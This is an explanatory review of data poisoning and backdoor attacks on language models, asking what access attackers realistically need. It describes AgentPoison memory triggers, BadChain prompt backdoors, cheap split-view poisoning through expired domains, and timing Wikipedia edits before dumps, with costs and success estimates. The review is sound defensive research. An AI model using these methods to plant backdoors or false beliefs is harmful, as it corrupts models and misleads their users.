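# Data manipulation attacks on large language models: which methods have worked, and what access they need

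## How language models take in data, and who can write to it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that developers adjust to correct its predictions on trillions of tokens of existing text. Anyone who can change that text has some chance of changing the model. Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding to the data a model learns from in order to change how it behaves.

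Many experiments show that data poisoning can work, but the researchers often put the poison straight into their own copy of the training data, which leaves open whether an outsider could have got it there. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reviews published attacks and concludes that researchers had not properly justified the assumption that attackers can reach the data. An attack's access condition is what the attacker must be able to write to, know or control for the attack to work. Judging whether an attacker could meet that condition takes some knowledge of how text gets into a model and who handles it along the way.

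### From a web page to the training corpus

Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, uses mostly text from web pages, which programs called crawlers fetch. Many developers start from the archives of Common Crawl, an organisation that crawls the web and gives the results away. Its August 2026 crawl captured 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains in two weeks (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). About a third of the addresses, 0.7 billion, had never appeared in an earlier crawl. So a page doesn't need a long history to be included, although many of the new addresses may well belong to old sites.

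Developers now publish outlines of their data sources using a European Commission form, the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl, the company's own crawler, private datasets from third parties and synthetic data (text that other models generated). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists similar sources, plus datasets from GitHub, where programmers share code, and Hugging Face, where people share datasets and models.

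Anyone who puts up a website can write to the open web, and so can any registered user of a forum or wiki. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model states that the company's crawler does not access pages that require a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA. This does not restrict who can write to the pages the crawler does read. Many forums require an account to post but let anyone read the threads, so their members can write to pages that the crawler is allowed to collect.

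Developers curate crawled web pages before training on them. They extract the text, then filter, deduplicate and sometimes rewrite it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented this process in *Olmo 3* for a model whose data and code they released in full. They started with 252.6 billion web documents from 104 Common Crawl archives. Rule-based filters removed blocklisted sites, pages of unusual length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and non-English pages, leaving 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies reduced that to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and recurring passages reduced it to 9.7 billion. Classifiers then sorted the rest by topic and quality, and the final mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents.

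That is about one document in eighty. Much of the loss was duplicates, and planted pages are not a random sample of the web, so this fraction doesn't give the odds that a planted page gets through. The relevant figure is the inclusion probability, the chance that an attempted injection ends up in the final training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) calculate it by multiplying three conditional probabilities: that the page accepts the text, that the crawler and text extractor keep it, and that curation lets it pass. Site owners control the first step, whoever runs the crawler controls the second, and the model's developer controls the third, so the attacker has little or no direct control over any of them.

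The separate copy of Wikipedia in Olmo 3's data dates from March 2023, while the web archives run to the end of 2024. An edit made to Wikipedia after March 2023 could have reached the model through a crawled page, but not through that copy.

Midtraining is a smaller stage late in the process. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens of selected text and practice problems, compared with 5.9 trillion tokens in the main stage. A larger share of midtraining data comes from purpose-built datasets, so the people who publish those datasets have more influence over this stage than the average web author does.

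### Example answers, preferences and rewards

A pretrained model continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with tools. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. They then use preference training, where the data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model on these pairs and use it to score the original model's answers. Direct preference optimization trains the original model directly on the pairs, without a second model to score answers.

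In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes it more likely to produce ones like those that score well. One common variety uses verifiable rewards, where a "deterministic rule-based verifier" (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026) scores each attempt, for example by checking a sum or running a program's tests. The model writes most of the text at this stage, so an attacker would have to tamper with the prompts, the reference answers or the verifier.

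Far fewer people can write to this material. OpenAI and its vendors create some of it with help from experienced professionals, and OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* also lists human trainers and researchers as sources. Anthropic hires crowd workers through data platforms, partly to choose between answers. A malicious contractor could therefore conceivably tamper with the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, but say its feasibility "is less well studied" than that of altering the public web.

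Ordinary users can also contribute training data. OpenAI may train on ChatGPT conversations and on sessions with its coding tool Codex, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions when a user allows it or sends feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons, and it may also use data from its employees' work with internal models. Neither company's public summary gives the share of training data that comes from users or the stage at which it is used, so outsiders can't tell from these summaries how much one user's feedback affects a model. AIAL, a group that grades these documents, writes in its scorecard *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's summaries describe the data "only on a high level".

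He et al. argue that training data is typically under the developer's careful control. This seems true of the example answers that staff and vendors write. It is only partly true of web pages and user chats, because the developer chooses which ones to use but strangers write them.

Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples and gets a private variant of the model, so they fully control that dataset but normally affect nobody else's model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this access from three other kinds: secretly adding examples to someone else's fine-tuning data, editing a model's weights, and publishing a tampered adapter, a small add-on file of weight changes that other people download. The last two require no access to the victim's data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks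 Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "model poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the training procedure and hands over the finished model.

### What the model reads while answering

After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed, but the model still takes in text. It may search the web or consult a retrieval store, a collection of documents that a system searches when answering but does not train on. Some assistants also have a memory, a set of notes saved in one session for use in a later one.

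With web search, anyone with a website or an account on a site that publishes users' posts can again write to the data that the model reads. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that in three open-source systems that search the web and write reports, between 16.7% and 23.4% of the retrieved addresses held user-generated content. Fewer people can usually write to a company's document store. He and colleagues point out that such stores are internal and that access controls can keep outsiders away, though this protection is weaker for a store that automatically files customers' emails than for a folder of staff manuals. An assistant's memory can be written to by the user and, in effect, by anyone whose web page the assistant reads and saves notes from.

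These attacks differ from training attacks in how quickly they work and how long they last, though a single forum post can be used for either, or for both at different times. In a training attack, a poisoned page has no effect until it has been crawled, kept during curation and used in a training run, which may be months away. Once the page has changed the weights, deleting it doesn't undo the effect, so the developer has to retrain the model or train the effect away. A page that the model only reads can work the same day, and it stops working when someone corrects it or the search engine drops it, unless the assistant has already copied it into memory. Only training attacks are strictly data poisoning, because the model learns nothing lasting from a page it only reads, but researchers often use "poisoning" for both.

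### Direct and indirect alteration

An attacker can alter training data directly, by editing the dataset, or indirectly, by changing a source and hoping that someone collects it. Papers that assume "control of 0.1% of the training data" usually don't specify which kind they mean, though the difference determines how hard the attack is. A contractor who writes a bad example answer has put it in the dataset, though a reviewer may still remove it. Someone who leaves a comment on a news site has not yet changed any dataset, and Graf and colleagues describe that person's influence as "indirect and probabilistic".

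| Who | What they can normally write to | Direct or indirect | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone online | Their own website, and pages that take posts without an account | Indirect | Weights, after crawl and curation; answers, through search |
| Registered user | Forum posts, comments, wiki edits; their own chats and ratings | Indirect | Weights, if the developer collects them; answers, through search and memory |
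| Paying customer | Files for a fine-tuning service | Direct | Weights of the customer's own variant |
| Contractor | Example answers and preference choices in their own assignments | Direct | Weights |
| Dataset publisher | The dataset they publish | Direct for the dataset, indirect for models whose developers download it | Weights |
| Employee | Training mixes, filters, reward checks, internal documents, as far as their permissions go | Direct | Weights and answers |

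### Backdoors, shifted beliefs and degraded quality

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. For example, a model might answer gardening questions in plain prose but switch to rhyming verse whenever a question mentions one fictional village. The trigger is the village's name, so testing the model with a thousand gardening questions that don't mention the village would not reveal the backdoor.

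Now suppose the same model has no trigger but recommends tulips over daffodils to everybody, because somebody filled its training data with praise of tulips. This is a general shift in beliefs. It reaches far more users than a backdoor does and is easier to find by chance, provided the tester knows how often an unaltered model would recommend tulips. A third kind of attack simply damages the model, so that it confuses planting seasons and gives worse advice overall. These categories overlap a little, because a backdoor can also do damage by making the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Li and colleagues use "safety alignment drift" for an untriggered change in what a model refuses to do, whether it starts refusing too little or too much.

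A backdoor has a second access condition, which is that someone has to supply the trigger. If the trigger is an obscure phrase, the attacker needs a way to get it into the input. But Fendley and colleagues also count sentence structure as a trigger, and Li and colleagues include topics. Users will bring up a topic on their own, so the attacker doesn't have to supply it.

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. It means little without the number of attempts per case, because more attempts raise the rate for the same backdoor. If the village's name produces verse on 30% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts will produce verse about 83% of the time.

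### Poison count and poison rate

The poison count is the number of poisoned items in the training data. The poison rate is their share of all items, or of all tokens. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of several sizes. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens:

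250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The smallest model was trained on about 12 billion tokens, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of its training text, a rate about twenty times higher. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, the documents' 420,000 tokens would make up about 0.000007%.

An attack that must poison a fixed share of a large training set requires far more access than one that needs only a fixed number of documents. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, or nearly 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could conceivably write 250 documents, but getting 155,000 through a crawl and a set of filters would take a large, organized effort. The number of documents needed to make up a fixed share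 also rises as training sets grow.

A rate can mislead if its unit is missing. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks make up 0.04% of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, but about 0.11% of the documents.

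## How to judge whether an attacker's assumed access is realistic

He et al. object that published poisoning attacks assume, without justification, that attackers can reach the data. They also argue that even if poisoned data gets in, its effect may wear off before release, because the developer keeps training the model on data the attacker doesn't control.

He and colleagues use Llama, Meta's family of models, as their main example when they discuss access. Much of the pretraining text came from the web, but Meta filtered out unsafe content and low-quality documents. It also supervised the writing and labelling of the post-training data. He and colleagues don't think smaller datasets are easier for an attacker to reach either, because people who fine-tune a model for their own use, or put worked examples in a prompt, usually collect that data themselves and can check it.

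The paper tabulates 28 works by the stage attacked and by what the attacker controls, to show how often they assume access. "Partial" access means the attacker can add some poisoned samples or change some clean ones. The counts below come from that table and add up to 30 because one work appears three times.

| Stage | Partial access to data, none to the model | Full access to data, none to the model | Full access to both |
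|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example answers) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference training | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning for a particular use | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Worked examples in a prompt | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval stores | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Partial access is the most common assumption, but who has it depends on the type of data. For pretraining data, it can be anyone with a website. For preference training data, it can be a contractor, and for worked examples in a prompt, it can be someone able to edit another person's prompt.

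Full access is the easiest kind to get for customers of a fine-tuning service, even though it sounds less realistic. An attacker who controls the model as well could be someone who trains a bad model and gives it away. This requires no break-in, but a victim has to download the model. The table shows how much access each attacker has but not how they would get it, so readers can't use it to tell which attacks are realistic.

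### The two "rare scenarios"

He et al. acknowledge that some works give examples in which the assumption holds, but only "under rare scenarios". They cite two, AgentPoison and BadChain. Zhen Xiang co-wrote both of these and the sceptical paper, so the criticism comes partly from someone who helped develop the attacks.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks agents that learn from stored records of earlier tasks. Each record pairs a request with its solution. When a new request arrives, an embedder (a model that turns text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers) picks out the most similar records, and the language model treats them as examples to follow. The attacker plants a few records whose requests contain a trigger and whose solutions contain a harmful action, such as a sudden stop for a driving agent. An automatic search finds a trigger that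 gives any request containing it numbers far from those of normal requests, so the planted records are the most similar ones.

The attack by Chen and colleagues requires an attacker who can add records to the store, has full knowledge of the embedder while searching for the trigger, and can get the trigger into the victim's request. They justify the first requirement by noting that a third party may host the store, or that the agent may draw on an unverified source such as Wikipedia, which an attacker can edit. They relax the second by showing that triggers found on one embedder often work on others, including an OpenAI embedder whose internals they couldn't see. They don't explain how the attacker would meet the third, and simply follow earlier backdoor papers in assuming it.

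*BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs no store and no access to training data or weights. The attacker edits the prompt, adding a false reasoning step to some of its worked examples and a trigger to the user's question. In the arithmetic tests, the false step multiplied the correct answer by 2.1. Across six reasoning benchmarks, the average attack success rate ranged from 76.6% on Llama 2 to 97.0% on GPT-4, with either a single answer or a majority vote over ten answers per question. All the models tested are now several generations old.

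Xiang and colleagues describe two situations in which an attacker could tamper with a user's prompt. The user might hire a malicious prompt-writing service, or someone might intercept the prompt by compromising the chatbot or a tool that formats its input. An interceptor can add the trigger, but an attacker who can rewrite every prompt in transit could alter the answers in simpler ways. The prompt-writing case is more interesting because the seller handles the prompt only once. But the trigger still has to get into the questions the customer asks later, which the seller doesn't handle.

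Calling the assumed access "rare" therefore seems fair for BadChain. For AgentPoison, it is fair for the attack as a whole but less so for each part, since many companies use stores that others host and many systems read Wikipedia. An attacker who can both write to such a store and influence what the victim types would be rare.

### Where the sceptical case is weaker

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues made the same complaint two years earlier in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). They cited dozens of papers that assume an adversary can modify a training dataset, and examined whether one actually could. Their attacker has little skill or money and no inside knowledge, only the list of web addresses that the dataset's maintainer has published. By measuring expired domains and the timing of Wikipedia snapshots, they showed that this attacker could modify the data from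 some sources.

He et al. accept this result and write that it "provides practicality guarantees" for poisoning pretraining data. The sceptics therefore concede that an outsider can get text into some pretraining sources. They still have good reason to doubt that outsiders can reach example answers and preference data, or that the effects last.

The Llama example also supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. Meta filtered the text after collecting it, and quality and safety filters catch bad writing and unsafe content more easily than fluent false claims. The assumption that an attacker can publish text somewhere on the web needs little justification, but it is harder to establish what happens to that text afterwards.

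### Names for what an attacker holds

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, supply standard names for these capabilities in a taxonomy for NIST, the US government's standards agency. For generative models they list four:

- training data control: inserting or modifying training samples
- resource control: modifying documents or web pages that the model reads while running
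- query access: sending one's own requests to the model
- model control: modifying the model's parameters

None of the four covers changing somebody else's request. Their separate list for predictive models does include changing inputs at the time of use, under the name "testing data control", and they note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and testing data. They also grade attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, a black-box attacker has little or none, and a gray-box attacker is anywhere in between.

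In these terms, AgentPoison needs resource control, testing data control and white-box knowledge of one component. BadChain needs testing data control and query access. These terms make papers easier to compare, but they don't establish whether the access is realistic. For example, "training data control" covers both a forum member and someone who has stolen a developer's password.

### Six questions for any claimed attack

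1. Can the attacker write to the source? A good answer names the account, purchase or job that gives the access, and who can get it.
2. Does anyone collect it? A crawler has to fetch the page, or a company has to index the document, while the altered text is still there.
3. Does the text survive curation? Researchers can test this by running real filters over the text in the form in which it would arrive. A result for one kind of poison doesn't carry over to another, since a filter that removes gibberish may keep a plausible lie.
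4. Is there enough of it? The poison count or poison rate that the attack needs must be no higher than what the earlier steps let through.
5. Does the effect outlast later training? For a system that only reads the poisoned text, the equivalent question is whether the text stays in the store and keeps being retrieved as the store changes.
6. Does it appear in ordinary use of the product? If there is a trigger, someone has to supply it, and the effect has to show in what users see.

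The first three questions are about getting the text in, and together they determine the inclusion probability. Graf and colleagues use it to work out how hard the attacker must try. To end up with *n* poisoned documents when each attempt has inclusion probability *p*, the attacker needs about *n*/*p* attempts. For 250 documents and an invented inclusion probability of 1%:

250 ÷ 0.01 = 25,000 attempts

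This is an average, so an attacker who made 25,000 independent attempts would fall short of 250 about half the time. Real attempts also aren't independent, because a spam filter or deduplication step that recognises the text may remove most of the copies at once.

Papers often leave open whether the poison's effect survives later training. Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated a successful end-to-end attack, because they don't show that the effect persists through realistic post-training. Fendley and colleagues observe that many data poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. This assumption lets the researchers check that the poison works with that procedure, which a real attacker would mostly have to guess.

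Even without a trigger, it can be just as hard to establish that an attack would affect ordinary use. Graf and colleagues tested their poisoned models by checking which of two competing completions the model gave a higher probability. This test is sensitive to a planted preference, but it doesn't measure how often a user asking a normal question would read a biased answer.

### Four kinds of evidence

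In a simulated attack, researchers add poisoned data directly to their own copy of the data. In a measured study, they check what an attacker could reach on real infrastructure, without poisoning it. In a live test, they use ordinary access to alter what a real system takes in and observe the effect. An incident is an attack that an outside party carries out for its own purposes.

| Question | Simulated | Measured | Live | Incident |
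|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the attacker write to it? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for that attacker |
| Does anyone collect it? | No | Yes | Yes, if the effect appears | Yes, if investigators can trace the effect |
| Does it survive curation? | Yes, if the researchers run realistic filters | Sometimes, by looking for similar harmless text in finished datasets | Yes, if the effect appears | Yes, if investigators can trace the effect |
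| Is there enough of it? | Yes, and best of the four | No | Only for the amount tried | Rarely, because the amount is often unknown |
| Does it outlast later training? | Yes, if the researchers reproduce that training | No | Yes, if the test covers a finished product | Yes, if the effect appears in a finished product |
| Does it appear in ordinary use? | Partly | No | Yes, if the test uses normal requests | Yes, if ordinary users met it |

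A live test gives the most complete evidence of whether an attacker's assumed access is realistic, but it is much easier to run on a search tool than on pretraining. Researchers testing pretraining might wait months for the model to be released, and a successful attack could harm its users. A failed test is also hard to interpret, because the crawler may have missed the page, a filter may have removed it, or later training may have hidden the effect.

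Reported incidents show that some attacks succeeded, but not how often attacks succeed, because failed attempts rarely become known. Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning attacks are "difficult to mount in the real world" because they require control over the training process, and list documented cases against an early chatbot, email spam filters and a malware classifier. These systems all kept learning from whatever input they received, so attackers could influence them just by using them. Most language models keep fixed weights after release, so these cases are only a partial guide to attacks on them.

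One study can contain both measured and simulated evidence. Graf and colleagues searched real crawled pages for comment sections, which is measured evidence. To avoid harming anyone, they then swapped poison into their own copies of those pages, which is simulated. Their claim about how many pages accept comments therefore deserves a different amount of trust from their claim about what the comments do to a model.

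### AgentPoison, question by question

Chen and colleagues tested three agents, all in simulation: one that drives, one that answers questions using Wikipedia passages, and one that works with health records.

AgentPoison assumes the attacker can write to the source the agent retrieves from. Editing Wikipedia is a realistic way to do this if the agent reads Wikipedia, but tampering with a store of driving experiences or hospital queries would take a compromised host, an insider or some way of making the agent store the record itself. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticises AgentPoison for this assumption and takes the last approach. Its attacker is an ordinary user who gets harmful records into memory just by making requests. This requires far less access, though it works only if all users share one memory.

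Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, also object that needing direct access to memory limits AgentPoison's relevance to real deployments. Their attacker can't access the memory directly or pose as the user, and can only plant text in things the agent reads, such as web pages and emails. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, uses a similar attacker. The field has largely moved towards the sceptics' position on this question by studying attacks that don't need direct access to memory.

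*Does anyone collect it?* The experiment did not test this step, because the researchers placed the records in the store themselves. Even in the Wikipedia example, the operator would have to copy the edited article before another editor reverted the change. The question-answering agent used a curated collection of 10,000 passages, and editing the live site would not change an existing copy.

One test is whether the planted text would survive curation. Chen and colleagues tested two defences, one that rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability and one that rewords the request. The attack on the driving agent had its final harmful effect in 56.8% of cases without a defence, 47.2% with the first defence and 50.0% with the second. Both defences act on the user's request, so these results show that the trigger can get past some screening, but they don't show whether a planted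 record would get past someone checking the store.

The paper's case for realistic access is strongest on how few records the attacker needs to plant. The attack used 20 planted records among about 23,000 for the driving agent (about 0.09%), 4 among 10,000 for question answering (0.04%), and 2 among roughly 700 for health records (about 0.29%). Even a single planted record gave an average retrieval success of 62.0%. The abstract's figure of under 0.1% is wrong for the health agent.

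The success rates need similar care. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, but the matching figure in the results, 81.2%, is the share of test cases in which every retrieved record was a planted one. The final harmful effect occurred in 62.6% of cases, apparently with one attempt each. Even that figure may be too high. In one health-record set-up, the model took the planted action in only 7.7% of the cases with successful retrieval, yet the final effect appeared in 68.9% of all cases, so the planted action can't explain most of them. Without an attack, this agent acted correctly only 32.8% of the time, so some of the counted effects may be its usual mistakes. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the final effect occurred with a clean store, which would have shown whether they were.

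*Does the effect outlast later changes?* No training follows the attack, so the relevant changes are a new embedder and new records. The transfer results suggest that the attack often survives a new embedder, but the effect of new records is less certain. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) retested Dong and colleagues' attack with six legitimate records already in memory. Success fell from 62% to under 7% on GPT-4o-mini, and from 53% to zero on a small Llama model. The test covered only one pair of patients, and AgentPoison should suffer less because its trigger steers requests away from legitimate records. Still, results from a nearly empty memory are weak evidence of how an attack would perform on one that people have used for a year.

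*Does the trigger appear in ordinary use?* Users are very unlikely to type it by accident, because Chen and colleagues optimised it to make requests unlike normal ones. An attacker with an account on the agent could type it, provided the harmful action affected other people, for example by deleting a patient's records. This attacker would have to be an insider, or at least a registered user, who can also write to the store. Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by using something the victim will type anyway, such as a patient's ID.

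## Controlling sources a dataset already draws on: expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

AgentPoison and BadChain both require an attacker who can already change the data or the prompt. Carlini and colleagues examined whether an outsider could get that kind of access, and found two weaknesses in popular published datasets. Some datasets list web addresses without storing the contents, so whoever later owns an address controls what people download from it. Others are copies of a site that anyone can edit, made at predictable times.

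### Buying an address that a dataset points to

Large image collections are expensive to store and distribute, and copyright or privacy concerns can also prevent maintainers from sharing them. Many therefore publish only a list of image URLs with captions. LAION-5B is a list of five billion such pairs, and the images would fill several hundred terabytes. Anyone training on it downloads the list and then fetches the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the maintainer did.

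When an owner stops paying for a domain name, it expires, and a new buyer can put any file at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the downloader gets a different image from the one the maintainer saw. The buyer doesn't have to break into anything, guess when people will download, or hope that a crawler visits, since the dataset's index already lists the addresses.

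To find out how much was for sale, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no such name, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They excluded names that squatters were reselling. Some of the results:

| Dataset (release year) | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
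|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| CC3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (roughly 41,000) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000) for about $60 a year.

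Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones have them too. When COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, an attacker could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the domains collected first to expire.

An expired domain is only useful to an attacker if people still request images from it. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each dataset, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged requests for twelve months from August 2022. About 15 million requests arrived each month, including traffic from ordinary crawlers. They counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested images from all six of that dataset's domains, requested at least 90% of the dataset's images hosted there, and made at least half of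 its requests to those domains for those images.

The researchers report over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. This total covers six months of tracking, but the server ran for twelve, so the full-year number may be higher. The count also misses any download that someone spread over several IP addresses. For one dataset, the researchers plotted the requests over time and found that most downloaders requested the images in the order of the dataset's index. That order is random, so the requests are hard to explain as anything other than downloads of the dataset.

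This study came very close to a live attack. Downloaders requested images from the researchers' server, which returned a "not found" error where a malicious owner would have sent a picture. But the logs don't identify the downloaders, who may have included a company training a major product or may all have been students.

### What the images could do, and to which models

The buyer of a domain controls the images but not their captions, which are fixed in the index. Earlier researchers had assumed the attacker controlled both, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing only the images would be enough. They trained one OpenCLIP model, which learns to match images with text, on a copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced some images themselves.

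In the first test, the researchers chose ten labels, such as "apple". For each label, they found 1,000 captions that contained the word and whose images were on domains that could be bought. They replaced those 1,000 images, which made up 0.00025% of the dataset, with the same unrelated picture. The trained model gave the picture the attacker's label in six of the ten cases. In the second test, they took ten harmless pictures and used each one to replace the images for 1,000 captions that the index marked as unsafe. A safety filter for an image generator then flagged nine of the ten pictures as unsuitable. The domains needed for each test would have cost at most $1,000.

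This evidence is simulated and comes from a single training run, with ten cases per test. It shows that an attacker can use captions they didn't write, if enough suitable ones point to domains for sale. The researchers don't report filtering the images between download and training, so it is unclear how many would have passed a developer's own checks.

None of this involved a language model. The closest connection is to language models that also take images as input, which developers train on pictures with accompanying text. Three datasets with image addresses came out after the first version of the study, all without a way to verify the images. They include MMC4 and OBELISC, which place images within running text.

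A corpus distributed as stored text isn't vulnerable to split-view poisoning. Common Crawl's archives contain the pages as the crawler found them, so a developer who downloads an old archive gets the old text, no matter who owns the site today. Someone who buys an expired domain could still put new text there for the next crawl. But the crawler would have to collect that text and it would have to pass the developer's filters, like any other web page, so the buyer would lose the guarantee of inclusion that makes the image attack so cheap.

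### Had anyone already done it?

The weakness had existed for years, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had exploited it. They searched for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different images.

For CC3M, the researchers had the original files, and they checked every domain that hosted more than ten images. One domain matched. It belonged to a squatter who returned an advertisement for every image request. Comparing exact files turned up two more domains, but their registrations had only lapsed temporarily before the same owners renewed them, and the images had only been recompressed.

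LAION-400M was harder to check because the only saved record of each original image was a numerical summary. Judging by these summaries, 183 million images had changed by August 2022, across 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains. The researchers looked at a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

This is fairly good evidence that nobody had carried out a large, crude attack on either dataset by then, but much weaker evidence against a small one. The researchers' own experiment needed only 1,000 images per target, and an attacker could have chosen images whose summaries stayed close to the originals. The researchers did not search the other eight datasets.

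### Checking downloads with content hashes

Maintainers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short value computed from the file that changes if the file changes. The download program computes the hash of each file it receives and discards the file if its hash doesn't match the published one.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B released hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download program that apparently sent about three quarters of the requests to their domains. The check is optional, and hashes protect only people who use them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of faces, had hashes before the study. Of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could verify them.

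A hash can also only show whether an image has changed since the hash was calculated. Nobody kept the original LAION-400M files, so hashes calculated later can't rule out an earlier swap.

The main drawback of checking hashes is lost data. CC3M listed 3.3 million images in 2018, and about 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those still matched the originals. The other 1.8 million had changed, but a photo's hash changes when a website resizes or recompresses it, just as it does when an attacker replaces it. A strict check would therefore discard 62% of the surviving images to keep out a handful of bad ones. A looser fingerprint that tolerates resizing would save most of them, but attackers can design images to fool it.

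The paper appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, whose reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no new weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the past decade lacked these checks. That is a slight exaggeration, because their own paper mentions YFCC100M, which distributes the data itself. But if the question is whether an attacker can poison a dataset, they have the stronger argument, because a well-known defence offers little protection when hardly anyone uses it.

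In NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend using hashes to check that nobody has altered AI data in storage or transit. CADE's summary, *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, reports that the agencies warn about both expired domains and edits timed to precede a snapshot. This advice doesn't show how many people now check their downloads. The prices and download counts date from 2022 and 2023, and there seem to be no newer measurements.

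### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Developers usually get Wikipedia from dumps, complete copies that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes on a schedule. If an article contains a false statement when it is copied, the statement stays in that dump even if a volunteer removes it from the live article a minute later. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for an attack that exploits this. Unlike someone who buys an expired domain, this attacker controls the source only briefly, so they have to make the edit shortly before the article is copied.

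In 2022, English Wikipedia dumps started on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs copied the articles in numerical order, which took nearly a day, and their pace barely changed from one dump to the next. By comparing earlier dumps with Wikipedia's public edit log, the researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when a given article would be copied. They could only narrow each article's true copying time to a range, which added up to about half an hour of uncertainty.

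An edit fails if the attacker makes it after the article has been copied, or so early that someone reverts it before the copying. Making the edit sooner reduces the first risk but increases the second.

To estimate how long a bad edit lasts, Carlini and colleagues went through all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by typical words in the editors' comments. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. This isn't the attack's success rate, because it ignores edits that come too late. For each article they calculated:

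chance of success = (1 if the edit comes before the earliest possible copying time, otherwise 0) × (1 − chance that someone reverts it before the latest possible copying time)

Suppose the log shows that an article will be copied into the snapshot between 14:00 and 14:50. An edit at 14:10 scores zero, although it might have been made before the article was copied. An edit at 13:50 has to survive the hour until 14:50, so it scores about 0.32. The researchers averaged the scores over all articles for different lead times, and the best lead time gave an average of 6.5%.

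Some of the researchers' choices make this figure too low. The formula uses the worst case for the copying time in both directions, and the reversion times come only from edits that somebody reverted, so a plausible falsehood that nobody notices would last longer. They also made choices that push the figure too high, picking the best lead time with hindsight and leaving out Wikipedia's limits on how fast people can edit and its bans on abusive accounts. They made no edits because they considered it unethical to vandalise Wikipedia for a study, so the 6.5% is calculated from public logs and nobody has confirmed it with a real edit.

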